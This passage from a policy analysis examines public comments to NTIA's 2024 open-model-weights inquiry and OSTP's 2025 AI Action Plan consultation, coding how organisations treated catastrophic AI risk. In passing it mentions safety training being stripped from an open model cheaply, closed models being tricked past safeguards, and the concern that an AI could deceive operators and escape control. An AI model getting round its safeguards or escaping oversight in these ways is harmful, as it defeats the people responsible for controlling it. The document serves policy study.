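Sources disagree on how many comments the inquiry received. NTIA announced in April 2024 that it had received 332 written comments, six more than Aaronson counted, and the duplicates she removed would account for the difference. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a web page by a non-profit that was then working on a definition of open source AI, gives the number as 362 without explanation. The simplest explanation is a typing error, since the two figures differ by one digit, but the Initiative may also have counted something else, such as attachments. NTIA's figure is safer because NTIA ran the consultation and Aaronson's separate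 count is close to it. Either figure gives a similar estimate of how common denial was, since ten denials would be 3.0% of 332 comments or 2.8% of 362.

### The marginal-risk argument

Rishi Bommasani and other researchers from Stanford and Princeton urged NTIA to concentrate on marginal risk, measured against closed models and older technologies such as search engines. A passage from their comment appears in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the final report of the inquiry. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

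1. Pick a specific harm, such as a terrorist using a model to plan a biological attack.
2. Work out how far the terrorist could get without open weights, for instance with a search engine or with a closed model that they have tricked into ignoring its safeguards.
3. Work out how much further open weights would take them. The difference is the marginal risk.
4. Base any special rule for open weights on that difference, because restricting them would leave the rest of the danger where it was.
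5. Weigh the difference against what openness brings, such as competition, transparency and research by outsiders.

The marginal risk of openness is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability of some catastrophe when developers may publish weights and *q* is the probability when they may not. Suppose one person puts *p* at 10.5% and *q* at 10%, while another puts them at 0.6% and 0.1%. The first person is much more worried about AI, but both think openness adds half a percentage point of risk, so they could sign the same comment to NTIA. Someone can therefore make an argument about the risk of open models relative to closed ones without denying that AI is dangerous.

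If a model gives a would-be attacker no information that a search engine wouldn't, then AI of any kind, not just models with open weights, adds little to the danger of an attack. This comparison applies only to misuse. Nobody worries that a search engine will deceive its operators and escape their control, so the comparison gives no reason to think that an AI system won't.

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and set three conditions for it. A risk counts as marginal if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, if it is greater than the risk from non-AI technologies and smaller AI models, and if it comes from future releases and adds to the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA added the last condition because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

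Under that condition, each release raises the baseline for the next one, so ten models in a row could each add a small risk that looks acceptable and together add a large one. NTIA seems to have seen this problem, since it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. But its three conditions don't include a way to add up the increments.

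#### Does marginal risk grow with capability?

People who worry about open weights can accept all five steps and reply that the difference between open and closed models will grow as models become more capable. A weak model gives an attacker little help whether it is open or closed, but a strong one could give a lot of help if its safeguards fail. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. NTIA cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from one of Meta's open models, Llama 2-Chat 13B, without making it less capable.

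OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA noted that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones existed.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model for designing DNA, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center argued that a developer can leave a dangerous ability out of an open model and someone else can add it later. The same comment endorsed comparing open models with older technologies to assess marginal risk, which is compatible with being worried about that risk.

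Open models also tend to catch up with closed ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may later appear in one that anyone can download. Commenters gave NTIA different estimates of the delay. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months for the open model that approached GPT-2 to about eight months for the one that rivalled GPT-3.5. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

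The reply's strongest argument is about the timing of evidence. NTIA conceded that proof of a danger might appear only after developers had released the model that posed it. If the government must wait for such proof before restricting anything, its restrictions may come too late to do any good.

Defenders of openness have two decent answers. The first is that governments can test the most capable closed models and use the delay before open models catch up, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". The second is that better models also help people protect against attacks. A model that finds security flaws for a hacker also finds them for the people who fix software, as NTIA pointed out, so marginal risk need not rise in step with capability. The second answer is more convincing for software, which people can patch within days, than for biology, where making and distributing a vaccine takes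 far longer than copying a file.

By this stage the two sides disagree about a forecast and about who should have to prove what before a release of model weights. Neither side needs to claim that an AI catastrophe can't happen.

### What the organisations argued

The table below applies the labels from the previous section to seventeen commenters. The entry for the Center for AI Policy is based on its own comment. The others are based on passages quoted by NTIA or on two- to four-sentence summaries by the Open Source Initiative, which had also written to NTIA in favour of openness. These commenters are not a sample of the docket, so the totals can't be used to estimate anything about it as a whole. A missing label means only that the argument doesn't appear in the quoted or summarized text.

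| Commenter | Argument | Labels | Text from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available | affirmation | its comment |
| The Future Society | Set "unacceptable-risk" categories and thresholds, but overly strict rules could hinder competition and research | affirmation, cost | Open Source Initiative |
| Transformative Futures Institute | Developers can give access through interfaces they control, so that they can block dangerous uses | affirmation | NTIA |
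| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Others can add dangerous abilities to an open biological model; compare the risk with older technologies | affirmation, marginal risk | NTIA |
| OpenAI | It could not have stopped state-linked hackers if its weights had been public | marginal risk | NTIA |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Judge open models by the risk they add | marginal risk | NTIA |
| Meta | Compare open models with older technologies and closed models | marginal risk | NTIA |
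| Databricks | The benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks, even for the most capable models | marginal risk | NTIA |
| AI Healthcare Working Group | The risks are real, but the promise outweighs them | marginal risk | NTIA |
| GitHub | Present evidence of marginal risk does not justify government restrictions | evidence objection, marginal risk | NTIA |
| BSA (The Software Alliance) | Consider specific policies only as people come to understand the marginal risk better | evidence objection, marginal risk | NTIA |
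| US Chamber of Commerce | Rely on sound science, not unsubstantiated concerns that open models increase the risk | evidence objection, marginal risk | Open Source Initiative |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Require solid evidence, to avoid reacting to "sensationalized or unfounded AI fears" | evidence objection | Open Source Initiative |
| a16z (venture capital firm) | Be wary of general claims about risk, especially from AI companies that want less competition | evidence objection, other | Open Source Initiative |
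| EleutherAI | Restrictions are costly and bring comparatively little benefit | cost, futility | Open Source Initiative |
| Alliance for Trust in AI | The belief that restricting openness will reduce risk is misplaced | futility | Open Source Initiative |
| R Street Institute | Arbitrary limits could lead to a loss of competitive advantage | cost | Open Source Initiative |

Marginal risk appears nine times, evidence objections five times, affirmation four times, cost three times and futility twice. Direct dispute never appears. The International Center for Law & Economics comes closest to a denial with its phrase about unfounded fears. A coder might reasonably record that as a bare denial, since unfounded fears are usually false. But the summary doesn't specify which fears are unfounded or why, and the wording may be the Open Source Initiative's rather than the center's.

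The four affirmations are not very explicit either. None gives a probability or mentions mass death or loss of human control. They count as affirmations only under the default rule for vague phrases, and a stricter coder who required a plain reference to catastrophe would count none of them. In these extracts, at least, both sides discuss access, evidence and baselines, and hardly anyone discusses the end of the world.

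Three of the four commenters who affirm the risk describe some kind of limit. The Center for AI Policy wants to keep certain weights out of circulation, The Future Society wants thresholds that trigger consequences, and the Transformative Futures Institute describes controlled access as a way to get most of the benefit with less of the danger. The Johns Hopkins passages contain the warning but no proposal. The Future Society also worries that badly designed rules could entrench the largest companies, so a single document can support limits and also warn about the harm they might do.

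Coding from summaries distorts some of these entries. The R Street Institute's argument has the cost label because the summary names no rival country, but the phrase "competitive advantage" suggests that the full comment may have named one. Twelve of the 31 summaries on the Open Source Initiative's list contain the word "innovation", and none mentions weapons of mass destruction, extinction or AI escaping human control. The Initiative supports openness and chose comments it considered "compelling", so its list would probably show this pattern whatever the full comments contained.

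Some commenters defended openness without discussing what AI might do. Chilson and Whitehair, in the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), relied partly on the success of open source software. They cited an audit that found open source code in 96% of the code bases it covered, including every one from aerospace, cars and logistics, where reliability matters most. This is good evidence that people can build dependable products from openly shared parts. It has little bearing on misuse, since an attacker gains little from the software in an aircraft's maintenance system. Software maintainers can also release a corrected version when they find a flaw, but the developer of an open model can't make anyone stop using the old weights.

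### NTIA's conclusion

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence about what models can do, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crosses one, for example by restricting access to weights. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

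An appendix illustrates how a threshold might work. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to buy the materials. If someone with a specialized master's degree could make one with supplies from a specialist seller that faced no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

On misuse, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than information already on the internet. Under the coding rules, this is closer to a direct dispute than anything in the table, because NTIA compared AI with a world without AI and found no difference. But NTIA limited the claim to models that existed in 2024 and added that later ones might be dangerous, especially if they got much better at multi-step reasoning. It also wrote, on the same page, that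 the comparison between open models and other sources of information "remains unclear", which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that there was no difference.

NTIA dealt with loss of control in an endnote. It called this an "as-yet speculative risk", said that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and concluded that it could not meaningfully discuss the matter in more depth. This is an objection about evidence, and it rests only on what agents could do at the time. They have become far more capable since. NTIA also acknowledged that open weights could make the problem worse, because people can remove safeguards and give a model more freedom than its developer intended.

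NTIA's firmest finding under the marginal-risk test was that open models increased the risk of AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, compared with both closed models and older technology. This harm is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, and most of the models used to make these images were too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the stakes are far higher, NTIA repeatedly concluded that too little was known to judge the risk.

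Groups that had argued for openness could be content with NTIA's report. The Open Technology Institute, which had submitted a comment asking NTIA to study marginal risk, published *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) to welcome the report on the day it came out.

### Did NTIA use the comments?

Aaronson was much less pleased. She wrote that NTIA "barely referred to the comments it received from the public" and that its final report contained no details about the public response. She had tried to interview NTIA staff about this, but they cancelled the meeting.

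The endnotes contradict the stronger claim. Fifty of the first 197 cite a comment or another submission to the inquiry, and many of those quote it at length. One endnote quotes seventeen commenters on marginal risk, including Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Another gives the views of eight commenters on how quickly open models catch up, three of whom doubted that anyone could predict it.

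Her milder claim describes the main text more accurately. NTIA seldom named a commenter there, usually writing "some commenters" or "one commenter", and it never counted how many people took each position. It said commenters "generally agreed" on the marginal-risk framework, but all seventeen quotations it gave in support come from commenters who favoured some form of it. Readers can't tell how many disagreed or ignored the idea.

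NTIA had also encouraged that agreement by building the comparison into its questions. On 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed, its head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. Aaronson cites this speech as her only evidence that NTIA listened, but it could equally suggest that the agency had settled on its framework early.

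The larger omission is of comments from ordinary people. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments that Aaronson counted, but the fifty endnotes name only three people who wrote on their own behalf, alongside Bommasani's group and more than forty organisations. Readers can't learn from those endnotes whether members of the public dismissed AI catastrophe or feared it. The selection can also mislead readers about organisations' views. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the danger of advanced AI, but the only sentence NTIA quotes from it in those notes is about the different degrees of openness.

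## The 2025 AI Action Plan consultation and the requests that followed it

In February 2025, less than a year after NTIA closed its inquiry into how risky open-weight models were, OSTP asked the public instead for proposals for an AI Action Plan that would spare private companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". The notice, which the National Science Foundation published, encouraged people to "suggest concrete AI policy actions". Although it listed "risks" as a topic, commenters who believed that AI would not cause a catastrophe had to go slightly out of their way to say so, because the notice asked for policy actions and theirs was a prediction.

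Most respondents wrote about copyright. The companies and advocacy groups that opposed AI rules wrote mainly about compliance costs, China and state legislatures. Of the seven submissions coded below, only the one from the Alliance for the Future gives a reason to think that the danger is small, and it is a borderline case.

### Who answered

The government released the responses on 24 April 2025. Within a week, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had used AI to extract the recommendations from all of them. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 responses, or about 93%. Around 95% of the individual submissions were about AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. Over 90% were extremely short, negative in tone and of little substance. About 40% were anonymous or used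 an obvious pseudonym, although OSTP had required a name.

If 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, they account for more than 8,800 responses, or about 88% of the docket. An illustrator who objects to a company training models on her drawings hasn't said whether she thinks AI could kill millions of people. Dividing the number of commenters who disputed that risk by all 10,068 responses would therefore make them look rare, even if most of the commenters who addressed the risk disputed it.

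*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), calls the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". That's hard to accept, because nobody drew a sample and people whose work AI companies had used without asking had a strong reason to write in.

Submissions from organisations are a better base for percentages. IFP identified 721 of them, while IAPP counted 755 from companies, non-profits, non-federal governments, professional associations and academics. Subtracting individuals' submissions from IFP's total also leaves 755, so both groups probably started with the same set and IFP excluded 34 without explaining why. The difference is too small to matter much.

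### What the organisations recommended

IFP's software found 4,784 recommendations in the 721 submissions, between six and seven per organisation on average. IFP tagged each recommendation with at least one of 20 topics. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. The table gives the counts for eight topics that IFP described in more detail.

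| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open source | 156 | 3% |

These counts can't be added together, because a proposal to test models for hacking ability could carry both the security tag and the evidence tag. (It is a coincidence that there were 721 security recommendations and 721 organisations.)

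The 605 recommendations on evidence of risks seem the most relevant here. They include standard tests for models, reporting of security breaches and malfunctions, research into how models work internally, and plans for government responses if the evidence changes. But a recommendation doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control would ask the government to test models, and so might someone who thinks the fear is overblown and wants proof before any law passes. In 2024, NTIA itself recommended collecting more evidence after finding too little to justify restrictions.

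Extracting recommendations also tends to lose denials of AI risk. If a trade association wrote that Congress should override state AI laws because superintelligence is impossible, IFP's software would look for the request about state laws, but the database would have no separate place for the claim about superintelligence.

IFP also compared types of organisation. Frontier developers' recommendations leaned towards deregulation, infrastructure and relations with other countries, and IFP found that these companies avoided subjects such as ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. This is weak evidence that they mostly left the case for catastrophe alone, since submissions full of rebuttals would probably have included some recommendations about how to measure the risk. But this was only a tendency in a small group, and Anthropic's first recommendation to OSTP was that the government should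 learn to test powerful models.

When recommendations named a part of the government to carry them out, the specific office named most often was NIST, at about 6%, or 8% including the AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tested advanced models. These figures can't be used to count arguments about jurisdiction, because an organisation can ask NIST to write a standard without having a view on whether states may pass their own laws.

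### Six worldviews

Carvão and his co-authors tried to classify the outlook of every commenter. They worked in five steps:

1. They wrote a prompt asking a language model to record who had sent each comment, to put the sender in one of three groups (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society), and to choose the two of six "worldviews" that fitted best.
2. They compared the answers of two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time.
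3. They chose Gemini because it cost much less, and added rules and counterexamples to the prompt to help it separate labels that overlapped.
4. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 9,583.
5. They corrected a few errors by hand. They also read 45 submissions closely themselves.

The 85% figure shows the labels were fairly repeatable, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The researchers also revised the prompt after making the comparison.

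Of the six broad worldviews, Accelerationists want speed and little regulation, Responsible AI Advocates stress fairness and accountability, and Open AI Innovators favour open models and data. Public Interest AI covers rights and inclusion. National Security Hawks treat AI as a strategic asset. Safety Advocates prioritise reducing "long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

Carvão and colleagues found that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" in industry, with Anthropic "a notable exception". Elsewhere they also count Intel as a Safety Advocate, because it recommended hardware that protects data during processing and tools for tracing where content came from. Both are security measures that a bank might want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. If anything, they apply the label generously, which makes it more striking that most companies did not receive it.

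Their finding for civil society is harder to use. They put 9,318 of the 9,583 comments they kept into that group, which included individuals, charities, universities, large companies outside the technology sector and every trade association. The US Chamber of Commerce is therefore grouped with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and several thousand people writing about copyright. A percentage for the whole group would be very weak evidence about the Chamber, or about any other business lobby that might have had a reason to dispute the risk.

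#### Why the labels can't reveal a dispute

None of the six labels records whether a commenter thought the risk was small. Suppose one company writes that AI will never be able to overpower anyone, so regulation is pointless. Another writes that AI might well kill millions, but that state laws would slow American firms and let China build the dangerous systems first. Under the prompt, Accelerationist and National Security Hawk would be natural labels for both. A civil rights group that dismissed talk of extinction as fantasy and asked for audits of hiring software would probably be labeled Public Interest AI or Responsible AI Advocate.

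The Safety Advocate label also can't separate people who accept the danger from people who don't, because it records what a commenter put first. The security company CrowdStrike warned OSTP that AI had let unskilled attackers reach "nation-state level cyber capabilities". Carvão and colleagues fairly describe its outlook as driven by national security, but it was plainly worried about misuse too. Wording can also mislead a classifier. The prompt associates the phrase "existential harm" with Safety Advocates, but a group at the Harvard Kennedy School used similar wording about democracy, telling OSTP that AI's power to manipulate voters would "pose an existential challenge to free societies".

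The filter is another problem, because Gemini discarded vague comments. One example the researchers give reads, in part, "It is a huckster scam". A single line saying that AI doom is science fiction might easily have been discarded too. This filtering makes sense for a study of policy proposals, but it would remove some of the bare denials from a study of who disputed the risk.

Carvão and colleagues describe 463 Civil Society responses that were assigned only one valid worldview. The main theme of these responses was that AI companies had stolen creative work, and many dismissed AI as overhyped. Some of the people who dismissed it may well believe that AI will never be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They also wanted stricter laws or even a halt to development, so a researcher who looked for denials of catastrophic risk only among opponents of regulation would miss them.

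Calling AI "overhyped" doesn't by itself directly dispute warnings about catastrophic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned the government that it could waste money on "snake oil" AI tools, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. In its comments on the Action Plan, the group also asked for standards covering both current and catastrophic risks, IAPP reported. The group could consistently think that many products on sale don't work and that a few future systems might be very dangerous.

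### Seven submissions, coded

The table applies the labels used for NTIA's docket to seven submissions. The row for OpenAI (2025) covers its whole filing, and the row for Anthropic (2025) covers what it wrote about security, energy and government purchasing. The a16z row draws on a summary by Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, and on passages that Carvão and colleagues quote. The last two rows use the executive summary of the Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) and the text of the Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). The Google and Meta rows are based only on quotations and descriptions in Carvão and colleagues and IAPP, so a missing argument there is very weak evidence that the company didn't make it.

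| Submission | Direct dispute | Cost | Competitiveness | Jurisdiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no | yes | yes | yes | affirmation |
| Anthropic | no | on energy permits | on energy permits | no | affirmation |
| a16z | not in these extracts | yes | yes | yes | evidence objection, futility |
| Google | not in these extracts | yes | not in these extracts | yes | other |
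| Meta | not in these extracts | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Center for AI Policy | no | no | no | no | affirmation |
| Alliance for the Future | borderline | yes | yes | yes | evidence objection, other |

Cost and jurisdiction each appear in five of the seven rows, and competitiveness appears in four. These counts exclude Anthropic's remarks on energy permits. Three of the seven submissions affirm the risk. The submissions are prominent ones, some chosen because their authors were likely to have strong views on catastrophe, so the proportions don't apply to the other seven hundred or so organisations.

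#### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI asked for federal law to override state rules on "frontier model security" for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government. It cited as an example SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI objected that 781 proposed state bills formed a "patchwork" that could bog down innovation, but it did not argue that the dangers such bills address were imaginary. It added that China gains from state laws because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

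On the same page, OpenAI proposed that the government help companies reduce "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models", and gave cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples. The affirmation label therefore applies, but only for misuse. OpenAI's fifteen-page submission did not mention AI escaping human control. But it told OSTP that the industry was approaching artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and that OpenAI saw no reason for progress to stop soon.

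Carvão and colleagues class OpenAI as an Accelerationist that "downplay[s] safety in favor of rapid deployment". That is a reasonable description of OpenAI's priorities in this filing, but OpenAI did not call the danger small.

OpenAI was more specific about danger when it discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. It wrote that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that these models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud. The warnings may be fair, but they also gave the administration a reason to favour American models, including OpenAI's.

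Google made a similar case about state laws and asked the federal government to pre-empt those that affect frontier models. It also wrote that foreign governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Google compared autocorrect with AI in an emergency room to argue that rules should fit the use. The comparison works well for ordinary products, but neither example addresses the risk if a model itself is dangerous, whatever its buyer intended. Meta argued that export controls on open weights would weaken the United States and help rivals such as China, and that conflicting state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment".

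#### a16z and Anthropic on evidence

Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault object to "onerous regulatory requirements based on speculative fear". This counts as an evidence objection under the default rule for "speculative". They would rather regulate harmful uses than the development of models. They argue, among other things, that rules on development are costly for start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff, and don't directly protect consumers.

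Anthropic also made regulation depend on evidence. It wrote that "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks", the law should require developers to test for them. On a quick reading the two companies agree that evidence comes first. They part over what to do while it is missing. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its own ability to test models, because otherwise it would have no good way to decide. a16z wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and fill gaps as they appeared. (It also proposed a national institute that would give researchers and start-ups computing power, data and evaluation tools, so it wasn't against testing as such.)

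Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with American and British government institutes had backed this up. It added that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the person asking made a malicious purpose clear, but it judged that R1 did not yet have abilities that mattered directly for national security. Anthropic stood to gain from some of its requests, such as tighter controls on chip sales to China, but a company rarely tells the government that its own product is becoming more useful to people building weapons unless it has some reason to believe so.

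Anthropic discussed loss of control much more briefly in its filing. It asked for a study of security measures that might be needed to "ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", which are models that act largely on their own. The brevity is notable mainly because Anthropic expected, in the same filing, that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

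The use-based approach fits harms that courts can deal with afterwards, such as AI-enabled fraud, where a court can punish the fraudster and compensate the victims. Carvão and colleagues point out that lawsuits come only after a harm has happened, and ask whether there are harms that a society would rather prevent. Mass death is an obvious example. A defender of a16z could reply that existing law already forbids people to make biological weapons, so the authorities needn't wait for an attack before acting against someone who misuses a model. But that law gives the model's developer much less reason to check beforehand what the model can do. This wouldn't trouble someone who thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, though Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault don't say whether that is their view.

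#### The Alliance for the Future

The Alliance went further than any of the companies. It said that extreme scenarios, such as AI becoming "an uncontrollable existential threat", "are not backed by evidence". It blamed fear of such scenarios on people with an ideological motive to restrict AI and on companies that want to hold back competitors. It also accused a "tiny group" of safety researchers of publishing "rigged experiments".

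Those sentences dispute the evidence and allege that the experiments were rigged. If they were, the results would be no reason to worry or to relax. The Alliance named no experiment or researcher, so readers couldn't check the allegation.

Its argument from history is closer to a direct dispute. The Alliance listed inventions from agriculture to the internet and said that each had changed society "almost entirely to the better". It said "fear-mongers" had accompanied many of these changes, as they do AI, and that the benefits of AI will likewise "dramatically outweigh" the harms. The test for a direct dispute is whether it would be odd to add that AI may well kill everyone, and here it would be. But a strict coder could answer that the Alliance hadn't committed itself to any probability, since large enough benefits might outweigh even a 5% chance of disaster. Under the strict reading, none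 of the seven submissions contains a direct dispute.

The historical argument has some force, because people have often predicted ruin from inventions that turned out well. But it doesn't address any of the four premises of the case for danger. Printing presses and steam engines couldn't make plans, so they are weak evidence about whether people would keep control of a machine that can. History also couldn't include a technology that wiped everyone out, because nobody would be left to look back on it. A good rebuttal would have shown where a specific argument for the danger goes wrong.

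The Alliance's remaining arguments resemble those in other submissions that oppose regulation. It warned that companies could face fifty different legal standards and that heavy regulation would help China. It also argued that the law should punish misuse of AI, just as it punishes drunk driving without banning cars.

#### Two phrases that could mislead a coder

The Center for AI Policy was the most explicit of the seven about catastrophe. In 2024 it had asked NTIA to restrict "high-risk" models without saying what the danger was. In 2025 it wrote that a total loss of control over AI could "kill millions of people", and made outside audits of advanced AI for national security its first priority. Yet it also told OSTP that most AI systems "are relatively benign and do not pose major national security risks", as IAPP reported. It said this to reassure start-ups and academics that its proposals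 were aimed at a few large models. A program that searched for statements of low risk could therefore misclassify the Center as a sceptic, though it was one of the most worried groups in the docket.

The phrase "high-risk" can cause the opposite error. In NTIA's docket, coders could take it to mean a threat to security because that was the subject of the inquiry, but OSTP's request had no such focus. According to IAPP, IBM asked policymakers to concentrate on AI that makes a "consequential decision", such as one with serious legal effects on a person. A bank's model for approving mortgages is high-risk in that sense, but it isn't expected to cause mass death. In the 2025 docket, coders shouldn't count the phrase as an affirmation unless the commenter explains it.

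At least one industry body addressed the larger dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, which submitted *FMF Response* (2025), is an industry-supported non-profit that exists to develop practices for managing the most significant national security risks from frontier AI. Companies could therefore leave these dangers out of their own letters while funding a separate organisation that treats them as real.

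### What ended up in the plan

The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP compared it with the comments from 755 organisations and sorted its actions into those that matched a trend in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. IAPP gave no counts, so its account is best read as an informed impression. IAPP had also submitted comments to the consultation.

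Organisations got much of what they wanted on AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The plan contained nothing on copyright, no proposal for a federal privacy law, and no clear guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, though all three were common requests. Most of the comments concerned copyright. When the White House released them in April, it took their "huge volume" as a sign of how deeply Americans cared about the future of AI.

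IAPP found that some organisations stressed innovation while others wanted more protection, but that even commenters who shared the administration's priorities "recognized some needs for guardrails". This suggests that few opponents of heavy regulation thought AI was harmless. It doesn't show that they feared a catastrophe, since many of the guardrails they had in mind concerned things like hiring and credit.

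The plan also partly addressed the concerns of people worried about the most powerful systems. IAPP noted that it called for investment in understanding how AI systems work, to make them easier to control, and for evaluations of their performance and reliability. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what it had told OSTP in March, and it welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. An administration that opposed burdensome regulation could therefore accept some requests from a company that took catastrophic risk seriously, as long as they involved testing and security and left developers free to proceed.

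One of the plan's measures against state AI laws told federal agencies to consider a state's AI regulation when deciding how to distribute certain funds. IAPP listed it among the administration's new ideas. The Alliance for the Future had suggested something similar in March, when it proposed using "conditional federal grants" to encourage states to regulate lightly. Nothing shows that officials took the idea from the Alliance. Its submission was the most dismissive of catastrophe among the seven, but the proposal appeared in a passage about jurisdiction.

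### The requests that followed

NITRD posted 333 responses to OSTP's spring request on the national plan for AI research, about a thirtieth as many as for the Action Plan. Officials said they would consider the earlier responses too, so people who had already written had less reason to write again.

At the end of the year, a16z answered a federal request about speeding up American science with *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). The firm disclosed that it invests in many AI developers and asked the government to prioritize technology start-ups. The subject gave commenters little reason to raise AI catastrophe, so we could infer nothing from a response that left it out.

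On 27 October, the last day for comments on the autumn request about regulatory reform, OpenAI (2025) sent OSTP an eleven-page letter, mostly about electricity, manufacturing and jobs. The company warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and asked for faster permits and looser environmental procedures. These are familiar arguments about cost and competitiveness, directed at rules on power lines and factories rather than rules on AI.

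OpenAI's list of rules that hinder safety testing included export rules. A developer has to work with sensitive information to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and export rules can apply even when the developer shares that information with a foreign colleague inside the United States. OpenAI said the licensing process was lengthy, and asked the Commerce and State Departments to give general permission for such work or confirm that companies didn't need permission. OpenAI also asked for similar legal protection for tests of whether models can be made to produce child sexual abuse material.

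This passage should get both the cost label and the affirmation label, because OpenAI objected to the burden of a rule that hindered checks for a catastrophic risk. A study that sorted comments into those for and against regulation would probably misclassify the passage, or at least miss its concern about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI also returned to pre-emption. In a change from March, it tied the protection to a voluntary partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. It said that states could still usefully experiment with policies on child safety, education and work, but it wanted the federal government alone to deal with national security. Again it did not say that state laws on frontier models addressed a nonexistent danger.

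In a smaller request, OpenAI asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with the Center from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. Companies would probably share more if they knew that rivals and hackers couldn't read it. But test results are among the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous, and the exemption could keep the results that most alarmed or most reassured the government from anyone trying to judge the risk from public documents.

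## Testimony to Congress from 2023 to 2026

Many companies that filed comments in 2025 ignored the question of how dangerous AI is. Witnesses at a hearing can't avoid it as easily, because a senator can ask directly and then ask again. If people in the industry think the danger is imaginary, hearings should be a better place than written comments to look for that view.

Congressional testimony is a slightly better record of arguments about AI risk than the public comments. In September 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that uncontrollable AI was science fiction, and he gave a reason. The other company witnesses discussed here either agreed that AI could do great harm or talked about licences, China and small businesses. In October 2026 the speaker of the New York City Council asked staff from four AI companies to quantify the risk, and none gave a number.

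### What Leach found

Leach found that three beliefs kept coming up in the six "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are competing with China to build it in line with American values and interests.

Leach argues that faith in AI's benefits makes any harm look justified in the end, and that senators tended to drop the caveats that witnesses attached. This faith is separate from any belief about how likely a catastrophe is. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet, and Senator Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". But the largest figure that Leach quotes came from Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. He estimated that AI able to match people in general would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He described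 the money as "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which sounds more like an explanation of why companies won't stop than reassurance.

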